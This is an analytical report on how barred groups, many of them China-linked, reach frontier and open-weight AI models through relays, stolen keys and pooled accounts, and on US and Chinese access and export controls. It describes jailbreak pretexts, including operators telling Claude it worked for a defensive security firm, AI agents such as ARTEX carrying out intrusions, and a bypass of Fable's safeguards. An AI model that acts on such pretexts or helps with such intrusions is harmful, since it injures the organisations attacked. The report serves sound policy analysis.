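In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation on its own, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' summary of Anthropic's findings, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*.

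Anthropic's country and ownership rules would have excluded GTG-1002, but the group had working access to Claude anyway. The published findings don't explain how, so they don't show which control failed. The group might have used a relay, a front company or a few people abroad with valid phone numbers and cards.

The group needed more than access to Claude, because Anthropic trains it to refuse to break into strangers' systems. The operators told Claude that it worked for a security firm carrying out defensive tests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar trick with Gemini. A Chinese group known as UNC2814 told the model to act as a security expert auditing embedded devices, then used it to look for flaws in TP-Link device software.

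Some attackers need only a small model. Google examined PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the victim's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and receives the coordinates to tap. Restricting access to the strongest models would not have affected its operators. Each request looks like a geometry problem about buttons, which makes it hard to recognise as part of an attack. If Google cancelled the program's Gemini key, the operators could replace it remotely.

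Commercial models were also enough for a Russian-speaking criminal to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* says the attacker got in through management ports open to the internet and accounts with weak passwords and no second login step, without exploiting any flaws in the devices. AI helped someone with little skill do this on a large scale. Other researchers found that the attacker had used DeepSeek and Claude to write attack plans. Investigators haven't publicly established where the attacker was, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's country block applied.

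In another case, the security firm CyCraft found a public shared drive with thousands of Chinese-language screenshots from a startup that sold hacking software. The startup had about 10 employees and at least four hacking groups as customers. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that during an attack on a Western think tank, the hackers copied an employee's database from the messaging app Signal and asked ChatGPT to help build software to decrypt it. OpenAI restricts access in mainland China, so if the hackers worked from there, they had bypassed the block. The startup charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its software, so it could easily afford any of the access routes on sale, including a private account at a premium.

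Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also work with other developers' models. Deepwatch, a security company, describes suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used a DeepSeek model for the reasoning and Claude Code to run the commands in attacks on government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 told reporters that a group called Slime22 had used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. This counts as a use of Anthropic's software, but it is not clear evidence that the barred group reached Claude itself.

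### Relays and stolen keys in attackers' hands

The most direct link between relays and state espionage comes from Google's report, which draws partly on Mandiant's investigations. It describes UNC5673, a China-linked group that has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. The group used publicly available relay software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google also saw another China-linked group, UNC6201, try to use a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them.

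Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't connect UNC5673's pooled accounts to a particular attack. UNC5673 may have used them to write malware, translate documents or do ordinary programming. It also appears to have run the software itself, so closing the commercial relays that serve students and programmers might not have affected it. Disrupting the merchants who supply those relays might have affected it if it bought its accounts from them.

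There is stronger evidence that stolen keys support attacks. In November 2026, Amazon reported that attackers had spent about a month using AI agents to steal keys from AI applications exposed to the internet. Cybernews' *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale* explains that the agents checked each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which they used to pay for the model use needed to find more keys. The stolen keys directly supported the attack, although the attackers mostly gained further access to AI.

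Amazon learned this because the agents sent requests to decoys that looked like popular AI services, and the requests contained the agents' records of their campaigns. The records named hundreds of targets, though Amazon warned that the attackers hadn't necessarily breached all of them. Amazon linked the activity to several Chinese groups with moderate confidence.

The same records described a separate campaign in which attackers tried to pass cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks with real-time deepfakes. Anthropic's identity check also relies on a live selfie, so the method is a plausible threat to it, but nobody has reported its use against Claude.

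Attackers can also use a victim's cloud account to run models. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspected a China-linked group, UNC6508, of doing this inside networks it had already breached. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who used an exposed access token to enter a cloud account, switched on the victim's AI services and requested more graphics hardware. This request suggests that the intruder wanted to run models directly, which would leave a model developer with nothing to monitor.

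### DeepSeek and the ARTEX campaigns

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group. The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model the tools to carry out an intrusion. A main agent divides the work among planning and worker agents, which record what they learn in a shared database. A human chooses the targets and gives instructions at important points. The program's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or any service with a compatible interface, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek.

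The campaign began on October 17 and targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the group targeted organisations in at least 14 countries. Some of those attacks may have failed.

CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations after breaking in, which is a firm minimum for the number of successful attacks. The company also told the news outlet CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That figure is an estimate because it includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in the evidence of a break-in.

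AI mainly added speed and breadth. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The methods were familiar, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a mail directory from 2022 containing login keys that the victim had probably never changed. The agent used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes. A better model might have worked faster, but the break-in depended on old stolen data and login keys that still worked.

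Vapor Panda didn't need a relay to use DeepSeek, because no American access control applied to the model and no Chinese rule is known to have barred the group. CrowdStrike hasn't established whether the group used DeepSeek's hosted service or ran a downloaded copy. The group also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify. If it was Claude or GPT, the group may have used a workaround to reach it for tasks DeepSeek handled badly.

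Other attackers made similar choices. The FBI analysed ARTEX installations under attackers' control and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models well ahead. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the bureau attributed this to the models' adequate ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. TeamT5 had given much the same reasons in August. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said hackers also wanted Western models but had to work much harder to get past their safeguards.

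Price matters to attackers because their agents process so much text. Vapor Panda's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. At that volume, each extra dollar per million input tokens would add $1,400 to the bill, or less if the provider discounts rereading recent text. As of August, TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful open-weight model, and researchers thought it was too expensive for hackers to run.

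The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a lone Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek after Western models refused his requests. If this is right, he had access to the Western models and switched because of their safeguards. The account is an AI-generated summary, so it is weaker evidence than CrowdStrike's, but it fits Li's explanation.

The table compares the cases that reveal most about access. "Barred" means that the developer's rules would have excluded the actor.

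| Actor and date | Model | Route to the model | Barred? | Who established it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, announced November 2025 | Claude | Not published | Yes | Anthropic |
| Russian-speaking criminal, January–February 2026 | Several commercial services, including Claude and DeepSeek | Not published | Depends on location | Amazon; other researchers identified the models |
| Hacking-software startup, screenshots up to February 2026 | ChatGPT | Not published | Yes, if in mainland China | CyCraft |
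| UNC5673, reported May 2026 | Gemini, Claude and OpenAI models | Accounts pooled through relay software | Yes, if in mainland China | Google, with no specific attack |
| Slime22, reported August 2026 | Claude Code; underlying model unclear | Not published | Yes, if it used Claude from China | TeamT5 |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | Not published | No known bar for DeepSeek; unknown for the other | CrowdStrike |
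| Key thieves using ARTEX, October–November 2026 | Not named | Stolen keys | The keys' owners hadn't authorised them | Amazon |

UNC5673 is the only group in the table with an established link to relay software, and nobody has tied its accounts to a particular victim. The table is therefore weak evidence that commercial relays have caused major attacks, but it better supports the narrower claim that barred groups can get American models when they want them.

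### Why the record is incomplete

Anthropic can search its own logs for attackers, but it has no logs of what Vapor Panda asked DeepSeek. Google also can't see how attackers use other companies' models. In May 2026 it reported that criminals had found a previously unknown flaw and written a program to exploit it, probably with AI. The code had textbook formatting and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. Google didn't believe the criminals had used Gemini, but it couldn't say which model they had used.

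Published reports can misrepresent which models attackers use, because misuse of some models is easier to detect. Suppose 50 groups use Claude and another 50 run an open-weight model on their own computers. If Anthropic catches a fifth of the groups using Claude, it can report 10 cases. If outside investigators find 2% of the other groups, they can report one. A reader would conclude that attackers prefer Claude by ten to one, although equal numbers use each model.

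Relays create a bias in the opposite direction. Anthropic may catch harmful requests from a relay's account and close the account without connecting the requests to a hacking group in another country. So the small number of relay cases is weak evidence that attackers avoid relays.

Investigators outside the AI companies usually depend on attackers' mistakes. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from Vapor Panda's campaign, CyCraft found an open shared drive, and Amazon's decoys collected the agents' notes. Careful attackers who ran an open-weight model on private hardware might leave no such evidence. Help Net Security reported that in a separate campaign that Kaspersky investigated, the model ran on the attackers' own server and the program on the victim's machine contained no AI.

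Sometimes investigators can only infer the model from the attackers' other software. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group, used generative AI to improve a published exploit. The group had also installed a coding tool from ByteDance on its server, which suggests but doesn't prove where the AI help came from.

The growth in attacks is also hard to measure. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October by the time it reported on Vapor Panda. ARTEX was spreading in those months, so much of the increase is probably real. But once researchers knew which traces ARTEX leaves, they could also recognise attacks they would have missed before.

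The FBI's finding about Chinese models applies only to ARTEX installations that somebody found and examined. ARTEX's developer is a Chinese engineer, and many of its known users speak Chinese, so they may be more likely than criminals elsewhere to choose DeepSeek. Even the Amazon campaign, which had a pool of stolen keys, used ARTEX. The tool's popularity is therefore no reason to think attackers have given up on American models.

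### How far open-weight models trail

Hackers can run open-weight models for free and without an account, rather than buying from the relays. Some malware instead calls an open-weight model through an outside service. Fishbein cites LameHug, which used a Qwen coding model on a hosting platform with a free tier to explore a victim's computer and steal data. The host could cut off such an attacker, but the attacker could run the same model elsewhere.

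The value of a workaround depends on how much better the blocked model is than those attackers can download. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that estimate is right, blocking a new model keeps its level of skill from determined attackers for about half a year, until they can download a similar one.

The estimate implies that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between August and November 2026. Anthropic's own forecast in June implied that other developers would release models with similar capabilities later, between December 2026 and June 2027. The two estimates could still be consistent, because Mythos Preview may have been unusually far ahead, and a gap measured against several models doesn't have to match the gap to one of them.

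AISI's estimate also covers only two models, and a gap in months is a poor measure of the difference in damage. If the frontier advances quickly, a model five months behind may fail at many tasks that the leading model can do. Test tasks also differ from real attacks, in which defenders respond and the attacker may already hold stolen passwords, which could let a weaker model succeed where a stronger one without them fails.

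The delay before attackers adopt a model can also be longer than the gap in tests. TeamT5's researchers saw hackers using DeepSeek in August, even though the more powerful K3 was available. Attackers may choose a cheap model that is good enough over the best one. A control on Claude would change very little for such attackers, who use neither frontier models nor the leading open-weight ones.

In June, before AISI's estimate, leaders from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model from China whose abilities had surprised American observers, prompted the newsletter.

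A comparison of two campaigns supports the same conclusion as AISI's estimate, although it is much less controlled. GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 targets. Less than a year after Anthropic announced that campaign, Vapor Panda attacked more than six times as many, mostly with DeepSeek. The groups had different aims and tools, so the comparison can't show how capable the models are, but it suggests that in late 2026 a group barred from Claude needed it less than GTG-1002 had.

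### Whether small models can repeat Mythos Preview's findings

Some critics of Project Glasswing argued that open models could already do what made Mythos Preview seem dangerous. AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding software flaws, tested this in April 2026. It isolated the code that contained flaws Anthropic had publicised and showed it to eight small, cheap models. All eight spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

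The main objection is that AISLE made the task much easier by showing the models the relevant code. Mythos Preview had to search a large operating system without knowing where the flaw was or whether there was one. AISLE also has a commercial reason to argue that the model matters less than the system around it, because it sells a system that combines models with other software.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't refute the result. A program can split an operating system's code into small pieces and give each one to a cheap model, so nobody has to know in advance where the flaw is. But if the code has 100,000 pieces and the model wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find one real flaw. A useful test would therefore give small models the whole codebase, including the parts with no flaws, and count both the real flaws they find and the false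 alarms.

After finding a flaw, an attacker also needs a working exploit, and Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing them. AISLE's result is good evidence that small models can understand some serious flaws once shown them, but it does little to show that an attacker with such a model could have done the same work as Mythos Preview.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the best evidence on whether AI helps is an experiment, since there is no comparable record of attacks. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

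Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the chance of finishing from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out luck.

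The trial would have shown it if mid-2025 models had allowed most novices to do the work, so the result still counts against the strongest fears about those models. Not knowing the steps probably wasn't the only obstacle, because laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to recognise when something has gone wrong.

The trial doesn't show how much Mythos 5.2 or another late-2026 model would help a novice, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with newer models. It also didn't include trained scientists. Someone who already has laboratory skills might gain much more from a model that can design proteins, as Anthropic's own scientists reportedly did.

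Its results may now be more relevant to open-weight models than to frontier models. If open-weight models are less than a year behind the frontier in biology, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, those available in late 2026 should at least match the ones the novices used. However, the gap in biology may be different.

### China's limits on its own models

The supply of free alternatives depends heavily on Chinese developers, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry released a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of leading AI models, including their parameters. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a model would fall under the rule if it met any of three tests.

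| Test in the draft | Which Chinese models met it by October 20, 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training | None; the largest had used about a fifth of that |
| At least two trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| World-leading ability, meaning a global top-ten place in performance, usage, safety or another measure | Unclear, because rankings differ and the draft names no ranking body |

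No DeepSeek model reached either of the first two thresholds, so the DeepSeek models that were most common in the FBI's analysis would need a licence only if they qualified as world-leading. They might qualify, because the draft counts worldwide usage as well as ability, and a cheap model can have many users.

The draft also proposes an outright export ban on AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. The same general coding model can serve both defenders and attackers, so the ban's effect depends on how the ministry defines a tool.

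Licences aren't yet compulsory under the draft, but the ministry required exporters to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes exports made without a contract, which may cover publishing a model's parameters online. The proposed controls exempt technology that is already public, so developers have a reason to release their next large models before the rule is final. This could briefly increase the supply of the models the draft is meant to restrict.

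An export rule also has little effect on hackers inside China. Vapor Panda could keep using a Chinese model there even if criminals in other countries could no longer download the next version. Li, the TeamT5 analyst, thinks Beijing increasingly regards strong cyber capabilities as strategic assets, which would give it a reason to keep them in the country while still letting its own agencies use them.

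Some developers have begun to weaken their models' attack skills before release. Ding and Anderson reported in November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive abilities and stronger defensive ones. Tencent removed cyber functions from Hy4, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the parameters of its newest flagship Qwen model private so that it can monitor users and refuse requests, as Anthropic does. Z.AI warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released GLM-5.3 in August, much as Anthropic chose to give defenders a head start.

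Removing material about attacks from a model's training data makes the model less useful to unskilled attackers. A capable group could still train a downloaded copy on its own collection of exploits and restore some of what the developer took out. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, called filtering the data a good balance between cost and effectiveness but said no method could remove the risk completely. Developers may also struggle to reduce a model's attack skills without making it less useful for defence.

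None of these changes affects models that people have already downloaded, including K3 and any older DeepSeek model that attackers have saved.

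## What tighter enforcement has changed

Claude has become less dependable in China as Anthropic has tightened its controls, but people there still use it. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED report, describes users who lost their accounts without warning despite using VPNs, foreign phone numbers and international payment methods. The same precautions generally still work for ChatGPT. Still, when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Chinese social media quickly filled with users' impressions of it.

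### Account bans

Xiaopai Liu, the founder who runs six or seven Claude Max accounts at a time, told Cheng he had lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. For a while, he bought a replacement each time. Even at $190 each, 20 accounts would have cost him $3,800. He said some of the problems he gives AI models would stump a programmer earning about $7,500 a month. An OpenAI model had left him with about five unsolved problems a week, while Claude usually left him with one. At those prices, it made sense for him to keep buying accounts.

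Liu has since begun to change his mind. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, and around the same time one of his customers complained of losing a paid plan. Claude couldn't find the cause, but Gemini traced the problem to what it identified as the customer's own attempt to attack the platform. Liu has added three Gemini accounts and says that if he loses another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini. The bans and a better rival probably both contributed, but he doesn't separate their effects. If he switches, he will still be using an American model.

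Bans also sent the researcher Macheng Shen to a market where he couldn't inspect what he was buying, and he paid 1,250 yuan for an account he never got into. When a seller refuses refunds after a ban, the buyer risks losing the money. A student who can't afford to lose $190 might reasonably give up or use a relay, where she can start with a small balance.

The number of accounts a developer bans is a poor measure of whether its bans work. Suppose Anthropic bans 10,000 accounts in one month and 20,000 in the next. It may have become twice as good at finding them, or merchants may have registered twice as many. The total also mixes spammers and fraudsters with people who only wanted help with their code. A more useful measure would be how long accounts last before they are banned.

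### The cost of a usable day

A buyer can estimate the daily cost of bans by adding the account price and the verification fee, then dividing by the number of days before Anthropic closes the account. The shop in Cheng's investigation charged $180 a month for Claude Max and $80 for Claude Pro, plus $20 for verification. The table applies the formula to those prices.

| Days before a ban | Max account ($200 in total) | Pro account ($100 in total) |
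|---|---|---|
| 30 | $6.67 a day | $3.33 a day |
| 10 | $20 a day | $10 a day |
| 3 | $66.67 a day | $33.33 a day |
| 1 | $200 a day | $100 a day |

These lifetimes are illustrative because there is no public data on how long accounts typically last. Cheng found no figures or verifiable buyer reviews showing how long the shop's accounts stayed active.

A Max account that lasts 30 days costs about as much per day as the official $200 plan, assuming the shop sells the same size of plan. If Anthropic finds the account after ten days, the daily cost triples. Some accounts never work. If half never work and the rest last 30 days, the average account lasts 15 days and each day of use costs $13.33.

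The formula leaves out the cost of the interruption. A programmer on $7,500 a month earns about $340 per working day, so a ban that wastes half a day costs $170 in lost work, nearly as much as the $200 account. The formula is also a poor guide to deterring someone who needs the model only once. An attacker who can complete a harmful request in one afternoon pays $200 whether the account would have lasted a day or a month.

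### Identity checks

Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID in April 2026. By July, an Indonesian digital creator had posted a video of what he presented as records of identity checks for Claude and a crypto exchange. The trade in borrowed identities therefore seems to have adapted within about three months, helped by brokers who already supplied crypto customers.

The checks may have raised the price of private accounts. In 2025, a seller charged $27 a month for a private Pro account with a VPN. In November 2026, the shop in Cheng's investigation charged $80 for Pro, not including its verification fee. Two listings from different sellers are weak evidence of a trend, but an increase makes sense if each account may need a person with a passport.

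The checks have had no obvious effect on relay prices. Qian found that in May, the month after they began, a dollar's worth of tokens still usually sold for 1 yuan. There is no good series of earlier prices, so a small rise is possible, but a large one is unlikely because one verification adds very little to a pool's costs.

If private accounts now cost more while relays are still cheap, the checks have probably pushed some users towards relays, where Anthropic can no longer tell which requests come from the same person.

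### Shared lists of relay addresses

Developers could also exchange the addresses of known relays. The White House promised in April to share information about proxy accounts with American developers, and the security agencies' September advisory added warning signs. Team Cymru's scans show that outsiders can find large numbers of relay servers.

A list works best against a relay that contacts the developer directly. If Google identifies such a relay and tells Anthropic, Anthropic can look for accounts that connect from its address and ban them together. The operator would then have to replace both the relay server and the accounts.

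Blocking listed addresses works less well when the relay buys access from an account pool or sends its traffic through household connections. Anthropic then sees the address of the pool or the household, which may not be on the list. Operators can also rent new servers, so an old list would soon miss active relays and might block the next customer who rents a relay's old address.

Blocking every listed address would also cut off companies that lawfully run the same software for their own work, so a match is a better reason to review an account than to ban it automatically. To judge the effect of sharing relay addresses among developers, researchers would need to know how long the relays stay offline afterward, because a count of blocked servers would again leave out their replacements.

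### The June 2026 order

The US government tried a much broader restriction in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

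Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The order kept relays from selling genuine access to Fable 5 through Anthropic for almost three weeks, but only because every account, including those of lawful users, had lost access to the model.

#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company confidentially that it needs a licence to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One covers military-intelligence uses and users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

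The order went far beyond those countries, covering foreigners everywhere except lawful US residents. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern, but said there was no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

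It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the exporter "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but doesn't receive the model's parameters or source code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules and said that potential access to technology was not a release.

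Commerce could argue that a model's answers are exports of the model because users can extract some of its abilities from them through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because of how the rules treat ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. Likewise, the possibility of distillation does not seem to make each answer an export of the model.

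An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order. Commerce defended its decision, saying it was based on an evaluation of the models' risks. "It wasn't based on a phone call," said Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, according to S&P Global. He added that such letters, unlike export licences, don't need formal approval from other departments.

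#### Why Commerce lifted it

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit.

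Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

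The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of the models no longer needed a licence. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

The new classifier gave the government a specific improvement to cite, but its practical value is doubtful. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker who could no longer get this help from Fable could turn to a weaker model, including one made in China. The government may have had other reasons for concern, since its evidence isn't public. The order showed that the government could quickly get commitments from a developer, but there is no sign that it prevented an attack.

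OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### The November rule on rented chips

The main new US rule since October restricts access to computing power, which Chinese companies can use to train and run their own models. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

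Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based, or with parents based, in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 334 of its newer B200s, would exceed the limit. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

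The rule barely affects the student in Shanghai, because a relay forwards requests and needs no advanced chips. But it might affect sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a supplier also needs a licence when someone uses the computing power to train or supply models for companies tied to the listed countries. An American developer that runs its model in Singapore for a Tencent subsidiary could therefore need to check whether the rule applies, if the service uses enough chips. It might avoid the rule by running the model in the United States.

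The legal dispute resembles the one in June. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such services, but Congress hasn't passed it. The November rule also removed the previous administration's export category for AI model parameters, so it didn't replace the June order with a standing control on models.

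### China's warning about relays

China's Ministry of State Security has tried to discourage relay use. It warned developers about data leaks in June and, according to TechRadar, also cited weak encryption and possible backdoors for espionage.

The warning didn't end the trade. In late August, Team Cymru still saw thousands of IP addresses in China and Hong Kong using one cluster of relays, and resellers were advertising openly in November. Some customers may have stopped, but there is no comparable count from before the warning. Others may have switched to private relays, which some developers already run to protect their code. Private relays address part of the ministry's concern but still get around Anthropic's block.

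### Whether the barriers help

Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users but makes access more expensive, which rewards anyone who can provide it more cheaply. The Great Firewall created a thriving VPN business, and she sees the same pattern in the companies that sell phone numbers, cards and identities to relay operators. These companies can also supply ordinary fraudsters, so the harm spreads beyond AI.

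Defenders of access controls can agree that workarounds will always exist and still think the controls are worthwhile. Anthropic made a similar argument about jailbreaks in its June 12 statement. It suspected that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so it tried to make them narrow or expensive and to catch the rest through monitoring. By the same reasoning, a country block can help without excluding everyone if it makes access cost more, take longer to get and fail at inconvenient times.

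For models on general sale, though, the extra cost deters the wrong people. The hacking-software startup that used ChatGPT could easily pay $200 for an account, but that price could put off a student. Delaying access doesn't help much either if people in China can try a new model within days of its release.

Unreliable access hinders long projects more than short ones. A ban can interrupt a laboratory that needs weeks to distil Claude, or an attacker halfway through a break-in. But a large operation can keep spare accounts, as the laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation allegedly did.

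Qian's other objection is that relays hide dangerous users from safety monitoring. If Anthropic served China directly, it could see more of its users as individuals. Honest users would have the most reason to leave the relays, so the remaining traffic would be easier to treat as suspicious. Relays would also lose income that helps them replace banned accounts.

Opening the Chinese market would probably shrink the relay trade without ending it. Qian herself writes that the issue is now cost as well as access, because Chinese developers have little money. Someone who pays 15 cents for a dollar's worth of Claude won't necessarily pay the full dollar just because Anthropic allows it. Criminals in countries where Claude is on sale also have reasons to use resold access. Opening the market would also defeat the purpose of Anthropic's ownership rule.

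The case for access controls is much stronger for held-back models. A merchant can register thousands of ordinary accounts, but can't easily produce thousands of organisations that Anthropic would approve for Mythos. Banned accounts are therefore harder to replace, and bans have a lasting effect. Even a delay of a few months gives defenders time to repair flaws before open-weight models catch up. The Discord group's access to Mythos Preview shows that these controls can fail on the first day, but one leak to a small group undermines the policy much less than an open market would.

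Qian's evidence comes from models on general sale, so it is a weak argument against limiting access to a short list of approved customers. The argument could become stronger if many individuals qualify for Defense Access, because merchants could then try to supply Mythos accounts in the same way.

### Ownership disclosure for resellers

The Atlantic Council wants to keep controls but make them harder to evade. It argues that rules based on named companies and countries can't keep up with businesses that move or change their names. It would require AI resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners, all the way down the chain. It also proposes tracking executives and owners of restricted companies when they reappear elsewhere, and coordinating the rules with allies.

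The November chip rule already includes a version of this idea. A chip supplier must find out whether a data centre's customers have owners in the listed countries. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the supplier must presume that the sale breaks the rule unless it can resolve the doubt. A similar requirement for AI models could make it harder for a shell company in Singapore to buy Claude through a cloud provider. It would also help a developer question a lawful aggregator about its customers.

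Disclosure would do little about the student's relay. The operator has no contract with Anthropic and doesn't intend to fill in a form truthfully. When an account belongs to a recruit in Indonesia, the name on it may be genuine. Disclosure therefore works mainly on companies that want to obey the law, and they would have to collect the paperwork while their illegal competitors ignored it. Smaller resellers would probably find this harder than a large cloud company.

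### Costs for lawful users

Tighter enforcement also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Some of Anthropic's customers have to show their face and ID to an outside company. With Fable, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention to help it study and stop jailbreaks. It acknowledged that this had "real costs" with customers. A law firm or hospital may not want a supplier to keep its confidential text for a month, even if nobody reads it.

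The classifier that helped end the June suspension blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sends those requests to Opus 4.8, so a programmer may pay for Fable and get an answer from an older model. Unlike a dishonest relay, Anthropic tells the programmer when this happens.

Checking nationality would be more intrusive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. Under an order like the one in June, an American company would have to check its employees' citizenship and immigration status before letting them use a coding tool. A Canadian engineer in Seattle on a temporary visa could lose access to Fable while American colleagues kept it.
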